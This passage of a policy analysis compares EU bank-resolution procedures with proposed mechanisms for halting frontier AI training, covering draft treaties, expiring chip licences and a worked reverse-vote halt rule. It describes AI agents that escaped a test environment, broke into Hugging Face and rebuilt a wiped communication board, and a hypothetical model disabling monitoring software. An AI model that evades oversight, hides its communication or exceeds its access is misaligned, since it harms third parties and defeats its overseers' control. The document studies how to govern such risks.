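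Two days later, on a Sunday, the European Commission (2017) approved Italian state support for the liquidation. Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, took over parts of both businesses, and deposits stayed fully protected. The outcome for customers was similar to that at Popular, but in Italy public money helped pay for it. It is hard to see why two banks whose failure posed no significant threat to stability needed this support. The Board applied a European test of the public interest, while the Italian government had its own reasons to avoid an ordinary liquidation.

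The 24-hour procedure never began for the Veneto banks, because it starts only when the Board adopts a scheme. Neither the Commission nor the Council could use Article 18 to demand one. ABLV, a Latvian bank in liquidation, later disputed the Board's power to decide against resolution on its own. It lost in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 11 December 2025* (2025). The Board welcomed the confirmation that it can decide not to resolve a failing bank without another institution's endorsement, and that this is compatible with *Meroni*.

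The Board therefore needs approval to put a bank into resolution but not to decide against it. This gives it the same kind of control over whether the procedure starts that let the Commission avoid fiscal fines. The consequences of not acting are milder here, because a failing bank that is not put into resolution still faces national insolvency law.

The Board next adopted resolution schemes in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, for the Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries of the Russian bank Sberbank. On 1 March, it decided not to resolve their Austrian parent company. Sberbank of Russia, which owned the group, challenged the resolution of a subsidiary in court. In its *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), the Court of Justice again held that a scheme from the Board is only a preparatory act. It also found that the Commission's endorsement did not directly concern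 Sberbank of Russia, which therefore could not challenge that either.

| Bank | Board's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Banco Popular, 2017 | Resolve | Sale to Santander |
| Two Veneto banks, 2017 | Do not resolve | Italian insolvency with state support |
| ABLV, 2018 | Do not resolve | Liquidation |
| Two Sberbank subsidiaries, 2022 | Resolve | Commission endorsed the schemes |
| Sberbank Europe (Austria), 2022 | Do not resolve | National law applied |

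The EU has since revised its rules for failing banks through Regulation 2026/808, which entered into force on 10 May 2026, though most of it applies only from 11 May 2028, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The regulation changes the conditions for resolution and the ways of funding it. The Single Resolution Board says the reform provides more options for small and medium-sized banks in crisis, so the Board may in future resolve banks like the two in Veneto instead of leaving them to national insolvency proceedings.

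## How draft AI agreements handle urgent halts

Euro-area governments wrote their 24-hour bank procedure into law before they needed it, but they have no equivalent for AI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) wrote in July that efforts to reach an international agreement were "still in very early stages", and described frontier AI as the work of several competing companies. Since then, no joint frontier AI project between states appears to have started or to be under open negotiation. The only designs so far are researchers' proposals, and none of those discussed below uses reverse qualified majority voting. Some would give a technical body emergency powers that need no prior vote, and others would make AI chips stop working unless governments renewed their permission.

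### Proposals for a joint project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually make agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state, and that access to scarce AI chips would attract members. Finke is more doubtful about a global project, arguing that it would take perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful relative to any one member, so few governments would have reason to pursue it.

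*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes voting rules for an American project. A board set up by Congress would have to approve the training of a large model each time the project wanted to pass a new threshold of computing power. The project could use simple majorities for reversible, lower-risk decisions and supermajorities for more consequential ones. The board would vote on whether to allow training, not on whether to halt it, so the larger run would not begin if members could not agree. If approval required four votes on a board of five, two members could block the run. But a danger discovered between two thresholds would not necessarily lead to another board vote.

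### ITER and Intelsat as models

Governments that set up a joint AI project would probably borrow from earlier joint projects. ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor, is an obvious model because China, Russia and the United States all belong to it, along with the EU, India, Japan and South Korea. Each member's voting share depends on its contribution. According to Forethought, the EU has 45.6% and the other six have 9.1% each, so the EU and any one partner hold more than half. But members must be unanimous on the budget, cost sharing, new members, amendments and the choice of director-general, so any of the seven can block these decisions, whatever its share of the vote.

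A joint AI project that copied this list could have trouble keeping anyone in office to recommend a halt. The United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments, and a government that disliked a director-general's warnings could block the next appointment when the term ended.

Intelsat handled deadlock better. After 60 days, the share of votes that the United States needed from its partners fell from 12.5% to 8.5%, so it no longer needed any European support. But the lower threshold applied to only some of the 14 kinds of key decision, namely those on satellites, the budget, contracts and launches. The threshold stayed at 12.5% for amendments, quotas and the rates charged to users.

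The falling threshold therefore made it easier to keep building. If an AI project copied it without changes, supporters of a new training run could wait for the threshold to drop, while a halt might still need the higher number of votes. The project's founders could apply the falling threshold to halts instead, but 60 days is a long time in a training run, and the run would still continue if nobody voted.

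Intelsat's members also accepted an imbalance of power that partners in an AI project might not. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, and the interim agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5% of the votes. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share at 40%. Forethought's note tentatively suggests that weighted voting would be feasible among Western allies, since most opposition to it has come from developing countries.

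### Thirty days without a vote

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a rule for urgent action. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task). The treaty would restrict AI development in every member country rather than create a joint project. The paper mentions a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

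The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban's threshold is slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, oversees a technical body led by a director-general.

Governments might have to change these limits quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone reduced the requirement by a factor of about 7.2. After another jump of that size, a training run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would previously have taken 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Restoring the margin of safety would require cutting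 the limit to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Article III of the draft lets the director-general immediately change the computing limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if inaction poses a security risk. A change lasts 30 days. After that it needs the Executive Council's approval, which any member can veto.

| What the Council does | First 30 days | After 30 days |
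|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change stands | Change lapses |
| Both members approve | Change stands | Change stands |
| One member objects | Unclear | Change lapses |

The draft does not settle whether one Council member can end an emergency change early. Article III says emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests that nobody can cancel them before then. But it also gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exception for urgent ones. The drafters' commentary says the technical body can decide rapidly, "though these decisions must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member", so the drafters probably meant to allow an early veto.

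If so, the emergency power is a reverse vote that the United States or China can block alone. It is still quicker than asking for approval first, because the change applies while governments consider it, and a government that opposes it must object to stop it. But the director-general could not keep a limit in place once either country objected. If there is no early veto, neither country can remove the change alone for a month, but an opponent can wait for it to lapse. The article does not say whether the director-general may reissue a lapsed change. Allowing this without restriction would make the 30-day limit meaningless.

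The director-general has some protection against pressure. The term is four years, and the Council can recall the director-general, but presumably only if both members agree, as with its other decisions. Appointing a successor also requires both to agree. Article III makes no provision for a vacancy, so one country could block an appointment and leave nobody in office to use the emergency power.

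### Approving and pausing a training run

A lower limit affects every developer, but a halt recommendation usually concerns one training run. Article IV of the draft, which covers individual runs, allows a run above 10²² FLOP to start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, approve it in writing. Either inspector can therefore block the run.

Once training has begun, the technical body monitors it and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue. However, the general veto presumably applies to this order too. If so, one country could cancel a pause, just as one country could prevent a run from starting. Article IV does not say that an inspector may withdraw approval halfway through, so the other country would have no clear way to stop a run already under way, although that is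 when new evidence of danger is likely to appear.

The draft is stricter about illegal training runs. A government that discovers one above the limits must halt it, and it can resume only if the technical body approves.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Nobody knows exactly where the edge is, so it makes sense to brake early. The published draft adds a practical reason to stop early. Before a dangerous model exists, governments need to control only training, but afterwards they must also control who runs it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

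Scher and colleagues kept the Council small because rules are easier to change when fewer governments have to agree. They also say the arrangement reflects the power the United States and China already have over AI. Other countries would make a serious sacrifice of sovereignty, since the limits would bind them but they would have no vote. The Council can invite some of them to its discussions and may admit new members later, but each one would add another veto.

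Rivalry between the first two members, the United States and China, may be the greater problem. A cut in the computing limit will rarely hurt both equally. If American companies had planned a training run just above the new limit and Chinese companies had not, the United States would have a commercial reason to veto the cut and China would have one to support it. The emergency power would probably work best against dangers that alarm both governments.

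### Chips that stop unless governments sign

Under the Scher draft, a pause order depends on someone in the host country switching off the machines. Other researchers want to design chips that need consent to run. Finke summarises their idea as governments holding the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. The two reports Finke cites describe several versions, and not all of them let a single government do this.

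Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe an operating licence for chips. A chip would run for a fixed time or a fixed number of operations, and then need a new licence signed with the secret key of a regulator or another government. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the licence could be delivered on a physical drive, so the system would also work for chips with no internet connection. The system would have to guard against forged licences. Unlike with a remote "stop" command, the owner could not keep a chip running by blocking messages, because the chip would stop when its licence ran out.

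*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies the idea to agreements between rival states. It relies on a device, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), that combines a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the AI chip is doing. The processor would enforce rules that expire after, say, three months. The chip would then lock unless enough governments had signed an update or extension.

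The number of signatures determines who can cause a halt. With ten states, the possibilities include:

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | States that can stop them by refusing | If nobody signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Chips stop |
| 7 | 4 | Chips stop |
| 1 | 10 | Chips stop |

When renewing the chips' licences takes seven signatures, four states can stop the chips by refusing to sign, just as four can secure a halt under a reverse vote that needs seven states to block it. But a reverse vote starts with a recommendation from the technical body, while the four states can let licences expire without a recommendation or evidence. The chips would also stop if governments failed to agree on renewal, even if no expert had reported a danger.

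For this reason, the basic version in Aarne and Petrie requires every government with approval rights to sign new rules, but lets a smaller number, such as a majority, extend existing ones. One government can therefore block a change but cannot shut everything down. Finke's summary fits a more radical version, which Aarne and Petrie discuss under the heading "Embracing Veto Power". They write that because advanced AI could affect everyone's survival, it may be justified to let development continue only if all the major parties consent. They think this would be more feasible if research chips stopped while chips that run existing services kept working under a basic set of permissions.

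They also consider licences that need a signature from only one of several major states, so chips would stop only if all of those states refused to sign. This resembles negative consensus in the WTO, except that a single supporter would keep a training run going rather than get a ruling adopted.

Expiring licences are a slow way to halt a run if they last long. A government that saw a danger the day after a three-month renewal would have to wait almost three months for its refusal to take effect. A licence for a fixed number of operations limits more directly how much further a run can go. Cutting the power is quicker than either, and Scher and Thiergart note that other countries could check it from a data centre's electricity use or possibly from thermal images. But the host government would have to cooperate, and any hospital or bank that relied on computers in the same building would lose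 them too. The Scher draft asks governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers, mainly to make monitoring easier, which would also make cutting the power less harmful.

### Hostages, false alarms and rivals

A government that can stop a rival's chips by withholding its signature could extort the others by refusing to sign until they shared their technology or dropped an unrelated demand. Partly to prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose letting a majority approve extensions, but if only three governments had a vote, two could still combine against the third. Requiring only one signature would create a different problem, because a government could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which rules they were running, though a cheating government might claim that some of its chips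 had been lost.

Some people would accept some hostage-taking because it lets weaker states bargain over safety or a fairer share of the benefits. But it also makes false alarms more harmful. A government that misread a test result could stop work in every other country, and the others might be unable to tell its mistake from a bluff. Under the Scher draft, a mistaken restriction ends after 30 days if governments take no action, whereas under expiring licences a mistaken halt continues until enough governments sign again.

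The chips could also increase the reward for cheating. In a simple model, Aarne and Petrie ask when a country would break an agreement and restart the race. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. *W* is the value of winning the race, *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first country to cheat wins. Losing is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe. Cheating does not pay if

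*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a country should cheat only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

Assuming that losing is worth nothing may make the agreement look more stable than it is. If a country that lost the race kept half the value of cooperation, the 74% would fall to about 61%. The model is more useful for comparing designs. If an agreement relies only on inspection, a country that catches a rival cheating can restart its programme at once. But if chips enforce the rules, a country that has secretly unlocked its own chips can race ahead while the others are still locked, and it can refuse to sign the updates that would unlock them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think inspection alone would probably be more stable, if it can deal with the dangers that led to the agreement.

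The technology may not be strong enough either. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing licences for existing chips through software updates would take one to three years. They thought it very unlikely that these licences would withstand tampering by a government, and suggested adding security cameras. Any such system also requires governments to know where the chips are. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists what governments would need in order to keep the option of restraining AI, including monitored data centres for all but small clusters of chips and close tracking of new chips. Under that plan people could keep using existing models, which the paper does not consider catastrophically dangerous. If models became dangerous to run, governments would have to monitor even small clusters.

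Sovereignty is probably the hardest objection to overcome. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways for the United States to prove that it would not use AI to launch a first strike, including a mechanism that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if it launched one. The paper considers it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today, and leaves open whether it should. The paper is about military restraint, but giving foreigners a key to American data centres would meet much the same resistance. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect major states to reject a system that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

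Finke assumes that governments will not have such keys and will comply mainly to protect their reputations. An agreement that left them too little freedom would then be easy to break, so Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This notice period is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, and is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The agreement would end after five years unless its members extended it or agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits, so deadlock would probably end the restrictions. Before then, a government that merely disliked a long halt would have no right to withdraw. It could claim that events were extraordinary, but the others might not accept this. Finke notes that governments still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear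 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has a similar clause.

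## A reverse-vote halt rule for a joint AI project, worked through

The following example of a reverse vote in a joint AI project is invented, and no government or researcher has proposed the design. Ten states share the cost of a 90-day training run and have one vote each. One of them hosts the data centre. A technical body with five directors monitors the run. If it recommends a halt, the recommendation stands unless seven of the ten states reject it within 10 days.

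### From evidence to stopped computers

On day 40, the technical body tests a saved copy of the model and sees it switch off monitoring software in order to finish a task. The project's founding treaty lists this behaviour as a ground for a halt, so the procedure begins:

| Step | What happens | Deadline | What can prevent or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three of the five directors sign a halt recommendation | 12 hours after the finding | Poor evidence, vacant seats, reluctant directors |
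| Notice | A registrar sends it to all ten states and the data centre | 1 hour after signature | A dispute over its validity |
| Objection window | Governments study the evidence and consult each other | 10 days after notice | Nothing, once it has opened |
| Vote | Governments that want the run to continue reject the halt in writing | Before the window closes | Seven rejections |
| Execution | Operators save the model, stop the run and preserve the logs | 1 hour after notice, or 1 hour after the window closes | The host refuses, or a copy runs elsewhere |
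| Review | A separate panel examines the decision | 30 days after notice | Missing records |
| Restart | The run resumes once it meets the conditions in the notice | None | The conditions prove hard to meet |

The directors need evidence they can examine themselves and show to governments. Outside evaluators today depend on AI companies for much of their evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a government that received only those conclusions would have to accept a very expensive halt without being able to check the evidence for it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further and entitles its technical body to saved copies of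 the model on request.

Even full evidence can support more than one conclusion. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who can assess such events but cannot stop them. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) raises the concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery. A government that agreed with them might want to hold the developer liable and let the training continue. The example treaty therefore lists behaviour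 that several laboratories could check, such as switching off a monitor, rather than requiring a judgment on whether the model is "misaligned".

The registrar opens the window on receiving three signatures and has no power to judge the case. In the example, any dispute over the notice's validity goes to the review panel while the clock keeps running, because governments contested the validity of the notifications that triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran. The notice names the directors who signed it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that the ability to warn or recommend a stop is not enough for control, which also requires identifiable people who can interrupt an activity in time and who answer for failing to do so.

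A halt can be carried out quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to take one of them down. But that was a company obeying its own government over a product already on the market, whereas the host in the example would be stopping a project on its own soil, perhaps after voting against the halt.

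### How often a halt would stand

Suppose each state independently favours the halt with probability *p*, and every state that opposes it votes against it. If a halt needs *k* supporters, its probability is the sum of C(10, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(10 − *j*) for every *j* from *k* to 10, where C(10, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* states out of ten. When *p* is 0.5, all 1,024 combinations of votes are equally likely. Seven or more states favour the halt in 176 of them, and four or more in 848.

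| Rule | Supporters needed | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 10 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Positive vote of seven | 7 | 1% | 17% | 65% |
| Reverse vote of seven | 4 | 35% | 83% | 99% |
| Negative consensus | 1 | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If governments are mostly sceptical, with *p* at 0.3, they reject about two halts in three under the reverse vote. At the same level of scepticism, halts still take effect almost automatically under negative consensus.

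Real votes would not be independent, because the ten governments would read the same evidence and some would follow an ally or wait to see what a larger state did. Suppose half of all recommendations rest on alarming evidence, which each state finds convincing with probability 0.8, and half on weak evidence, which each finds convincing with probability 0.2. The average probability is still 0.5, but the positive vote now produces a halt 44% of the time and the reverse vote 56%. The gap shrinks from 66 percentage points to 12. If all ten states always agreed, the voting rule would make no difference. Reversing the vote therefore matters most when the evidence divides governments. Under the reverse vote, four states that always vote together could also secure every halt they wanted.

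These figures also assume that the technical body has recommended a halt. If it does so in only 20% of the cases in which its treaty would allow one, the reverse vote halts the project in 17% of those cases instead of 83%, the same share as a positive vote would if the body always recommended a halt. The reverse vote yields 4.8 times as many halts from the same recommendations, so it loses its advantage if it makes the directors recommend halts one-fifth as often. That would be a large effect, but the European Commission's preference for zero fines suggests that a proposer with a nearly final say can become very cautious. Moving to negative consensus would barely help, because the project still could not be halted in more than 20% of those cases.

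A voting rule that protects good recommendations protects mistaken ones too. Suppose the technical body assesses 100 training runs, of which ten are dangerous. It correctly recommends halting eight of the ten, and wrongly recommends halting nine of the 90 safe ones. What happens next depends on whether governments can tell a good recommendation from a bad one:

| How well governments judge | Rule | Correct halts (of 8) | Mistaken halts (of 9) |
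|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot tell (*p* = 0.5 for both) | Positive vote of seven | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| They cannot tell (*p* = 0.5 for both) | Reverse vote of seven | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Fairly well (*p* = 0.7 if correct, 0.3 if mistaken) | Positive vote of seven | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Fairly well (*p* = 0.7 if correct, 0.3 if mistaken) | Reverse vote of seven | 7.9 | 3.2 |

If governments cannot tell correct recommendations from mistaken ones, both pass equally often, and the voting rule changes only the number of halts. If they judge fairly well, switching to the reverse vote adds about 2.7 correct halts and 3.1 mistaken ones. The switch is then worthwhile if letting a dangerous run continue does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a mistaken halt. The required ratio would be higher if the technical body were less accurate or dangerous runs were rarer. If only one run in 100 were dangerous and the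 error rates stayed the same, it would be about 12.

### Whether 10 days is fast enough

One measure of the pace of AI work is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put its doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, on largely software tasks. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/110) in *t* days:

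| Objection window | Growth in time horizons | Share of a 90-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.6% | 1% |
| 10 days | 6.5% | 11% |
| 30 days | 21% | 33% |

The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which would put growth over 30 days between 19% and 23%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. The trend also describes successive models across the industry, not the progress of one training run, so it only roughly indicates how much a delay matters. A particular model might gain no dangerous capabilities in its last 30 days of training, or it might gain all of them in a single day.

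Incidents can move faster than any of these windows. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) dates the hacking of Hugging Face to 9–13 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that one stage, in which the agents gained administrator control of several groups of the company's computers, took under 13 hours. If governments had received a halt recommendation at the start of that stage and the agents had kept running until the vote, even a 24-hour window would have closed after the stage had ended, and a 10-day window would have closed after the whole attack had ended. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar problem. It requires a state that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The drafters call this timeline aggressive, but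 the attack took only about four days.

The example's procedure can avoid this by having the operators stop the run an hour after notice, while governments spend the 10 days deciding whether it should stay stopped. Governments that oppose the halt then have a reason to decide quickly instead of gaining from delay. A longer window also becomes much less dangerous, so ministers can have time to read the evidence.

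With an immediate halt, a mistaken recommendation leaves the computers idle even if governments later reject it. Ending the halt as soon as the seventh rejection arrives would limit the idle time. In the example with 100 runs, the nine mistaken recommendations would idle the computers for at most 90 days out of 9,000 if governments rejected them all. Mistaken halts that governments fail to reject would do more harm. Developers save their models regularly during training, so a pause need not destroy much work. To prevent the directors from stopping a run repeatedly, the treaty could let them use the immediate halt only once on the same evidence. A second recommendation on that evidence would take effect only after the window for rejecting it had closed.

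Neither version would have stopped the July attack, because nobody could have recommended a halt in time. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack's origins went back to 7 May, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic that month but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. According to Willison, OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems and began investigating on 19 July, but did not realise until the next day that the break-in at Hugging Face was part of the same incident. The 73 days from 7 May to 19 July are more than twice the longest window in the table. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. A technical body would probably need similar tools, and should prepare its evidence before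 it issues a recommendation, as the euro area's Single Resolution Board did before it sold Banco Popular.

### Who appoints the directors

If each appointment needed all ten states, one government could gradually empty the technical body, as the United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body. The project could instead require a two-thirds vote, which here means seven states. Forethought lists two-thirds requirements for choosing the heads of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the IAEA. But a candidate who has recommended unpopular halts may still struggle to win seven votes. In the model with *p* at 0.5, a candidate would win them only 17% of the time. Directors should therefore stay in office until a successor takes over.

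This gives governments that like the current directors a reason to block their successors. If they did so for long enough, an unaccountable group of experts would control the ten states' most expensive project. One answer is to apply a reverse vote to appointments too. An independent committee would nominate a successor, who would take office unless seven states objected within 30 days. The committee's members would need fixed terms and the same protection against vacancies, or governments would fight over appointments to the committee instead.

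Collecting signatures from three of the five directors may also take longer than a decision by one official. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes multinational protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting deployments, and takes the WHO's emergency committee as its model. That committee advises the director-general, who makes the decision. A single official is quicker, but a government can pressure one official more easily than it can single out one of several directors who share the decision. Since the example already allows 12 hours for signatures, the time saved is probably not worth the greater exposure to pressure.

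### A duty to recommend a halt

In the model, getting the technical body to act seems to matter more than changing the voting threshold. If a duty to recommend halts raised the chance of a recommendation from 20% to 60%, the reverse vote would produce a halt in 50% of eligible cases, up from 17%. People who have the power to stop something may not use it. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man was trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it. Riders walked past him, though any of them could have pressed the marked stop button.

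A duty would work best for dangers that the founding states can define in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move by an amount fixed beforehand, so nobody has to decide in a panic. But measuring what an AI model can do is harder than reading a share price. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judged in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that capability thresholds would still take significant effort to put into practice. A threshold could be set so low that it stops safe runs or so high that it misses dangerous ones. Developers might also train a model to stay just below the threshold.

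The directors would therefore need discretion to act on dangers that nobody had foreseen, and a duty to act on the behaviour listed in the treaty. This leaves a gap if they see an unlisted danger and do nothing. To close it, the treaty could let any three states demand an assessment, which the body would have to publish to all members within 48 hours. If it missed the deadline, the run would pause until the assessment arrived. Three states could abuse this by filing repeated demands, so each state might be limited to one a year. The directors could still conclude that there was no danger, but they would have to sign that conclusion by name.

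The review panel also affects directors' willingness to recommend a halt. If it punished them whenever a halt later looked unnecessary, they would recommend only the halts that were easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviews to judge whether decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings, rather than how things turned out. They give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The panel should also examine decisions not to recommend a halt, because otherwise directors would always be safer staying silent.

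### The host's vote and vetoes for leading powers

Under the EU's rules, the country facing a fine has no vote on it. In a joint project, it is less clear who should lose a vote, because all ten states have paid for the run. The host has an additional interest because the data centre brings it jobs and probably influence. If the host always rejected halts and the other nine states each favoured them with probability 0.5, the chance of a halt standing under the reverse vote would fall from 83% to 75%. Excluding the host but still requiring seven rejections would raise the chance to 91%, because any three of the remaining nine states could then protect a halt. Requiring only six rejections would bring it back to 75%, the same as if the host had voted to reject the halt.

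Excluding the host also creates a practical problem, because the other states need its cooperation most. It could fairly complain that foreigners had shut down a building on its territory without giving it a say. Letting it vote seems better in a project with shared costs. If the halt applied to a separate national programme, the argument for excluding the state running it would be much stronger.

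Leading powers will probably ask for more than an equal vote. Suppose two of the ten states own most of the chips and refuse to join without special rights. The effect depends on what those rights allow them to do:

| Right of the two leading states | Chance that a halt stands (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| Either can cancel a halt | 24% |
| Both together can cancel a halt | 67% |
| Either can protect a halt from rejection | 91% |

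Seven rejections also cancel a halt in the first three rows. If either leading state could cancel a halt on its own, the project would be little better off than under a positive vote of seven, even though opponents would still have to act. The right to protect a halt, which resembles the permanent members' power to bring back sanctions on Iran, would make the rule stricter.

A leading state would probably object that it was supplying most of the computers and that eight smaller partners could use a halt to slow it down. It might also ignore a halt that it had opposed but could not veto. Letting the two leading states cancel a halt jointly is a reasonable compromise, since neither could be forced to continue a halt that both thought mistaken. If the two were close allies, they would often agree, and the smaller states would have less protection than one would expect from the 67% figure. If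 they were rivals, one would often have a reason to keep the other's favourite project stopped.

### Expiry and restart

An expiry date reassures governments that a mistaken halt will not last forever. Under the draft treaty's emergency rule, a change lapses after 30 days without further approval. A similar rule would end most of the ten-state project's halts after a month, even if no government had changed its mind and nobody had fixed the model. With *p* at 0.5, a halt stands 83% of the time, but at least seven states would vote to extend it only 17% of the time, so about four in five halts would lapse.

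A halt could instead last until the run met the conditions in the notice, with a new reverse vote every 30 days. Before each vote, the directors would have to report what had changed and why the danger remained, and the halt would continue unless seven states rejected it. If the directors failed to report on time, the halt would lapse. Seven states could also end it between reports. The directors would therefore have to keep justifying the halt, but opponents could not end it simply by waiting.

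The rule for restarting is easy to neglect. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specified when it could resume. The American order of June 2026 did lead to an orderly restart. Anthropic trained a classifier, a filter that detects certain requests, to block the method that had alarmed the government. Access returned in stages, and the public model was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. But the government had not disclosed a specific national-security finding, and the company maintained that the weakness was narrow and already known. Clear conditions in the original order would have made it easier to tell whether the classifier had solved the problem or just ended the dispute.

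OpenAI's experience illustrates the danger of restarting too soon. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the company rebuilt a service its agents had been using and wiped the message board on which they communicated, but the agents built a new board within days of evaluations resuming. Wiping the first board had not removed whatever led the agents to create it. A halt notice should therefore require an explanation of the cause and a test that the repaired model has to pass.

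If restarting required seven votes in favour, any four states could block a restart to extract concessions, as they could with expiring chip licences, so the example uses a reverse vote here too. Once the model passes the test, the directors recommend a restart, which takes effect after five days unless seven states reject it. But directors who called for a halt may be reluctant to admit that the danger has passed, so the developers should be able to take the test results to the review panel, which could recommend the restart itself.

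### Who controls the computers

The host can comply with a halt in minutes or ignore it. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues saw no technological obstacles to controls at the level of the data centre, such as switches that turn off its chips, but judged that controls inside the chips lacked even working prototypes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that hardware enforcement still did not exist at a standard suitable for governance. For now, a joint project would have to rely on people at the site.

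Inspectors from several states could work permanently at the host's data centre, with authority to cut the power. The host's police could still remove them, but everyone would then know the host had broken the treaty. Splitting the training run between data centres in three countries would give more protection, because any one country could interrupt it and none could continue at full speed alone. This would make training slower and more complicated, and a host with a copy of the model could still continue with fewer chips.

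The project therefore needs to protect the saved model as well as the computers. Fortune (2026) reported that after the July attack, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" an internal prototype that had taken part. A joint project could encrypt a halted model and divide the key so that any seven states could unlock it together, the same number that can reject a halt. But restarting under the reverse vote would then be difficult, because governments that stayed silent would not supply their parts of the key. The registrar could hold a second complete key and release it when the restart window closed. The states would have to trust the registrar and be confident that nobody had kept an unencrypted copy.

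If a copy of the model escaped, stopping the run would not be enough. *The Closing Window* discusses how governments could control the use of models that are already dangerous, either by looking for prohibited activities on AI chips or by checking that the chips run only approved models. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centres, but doubt that anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. The number of states needed to reject a halt would then hardly matter.

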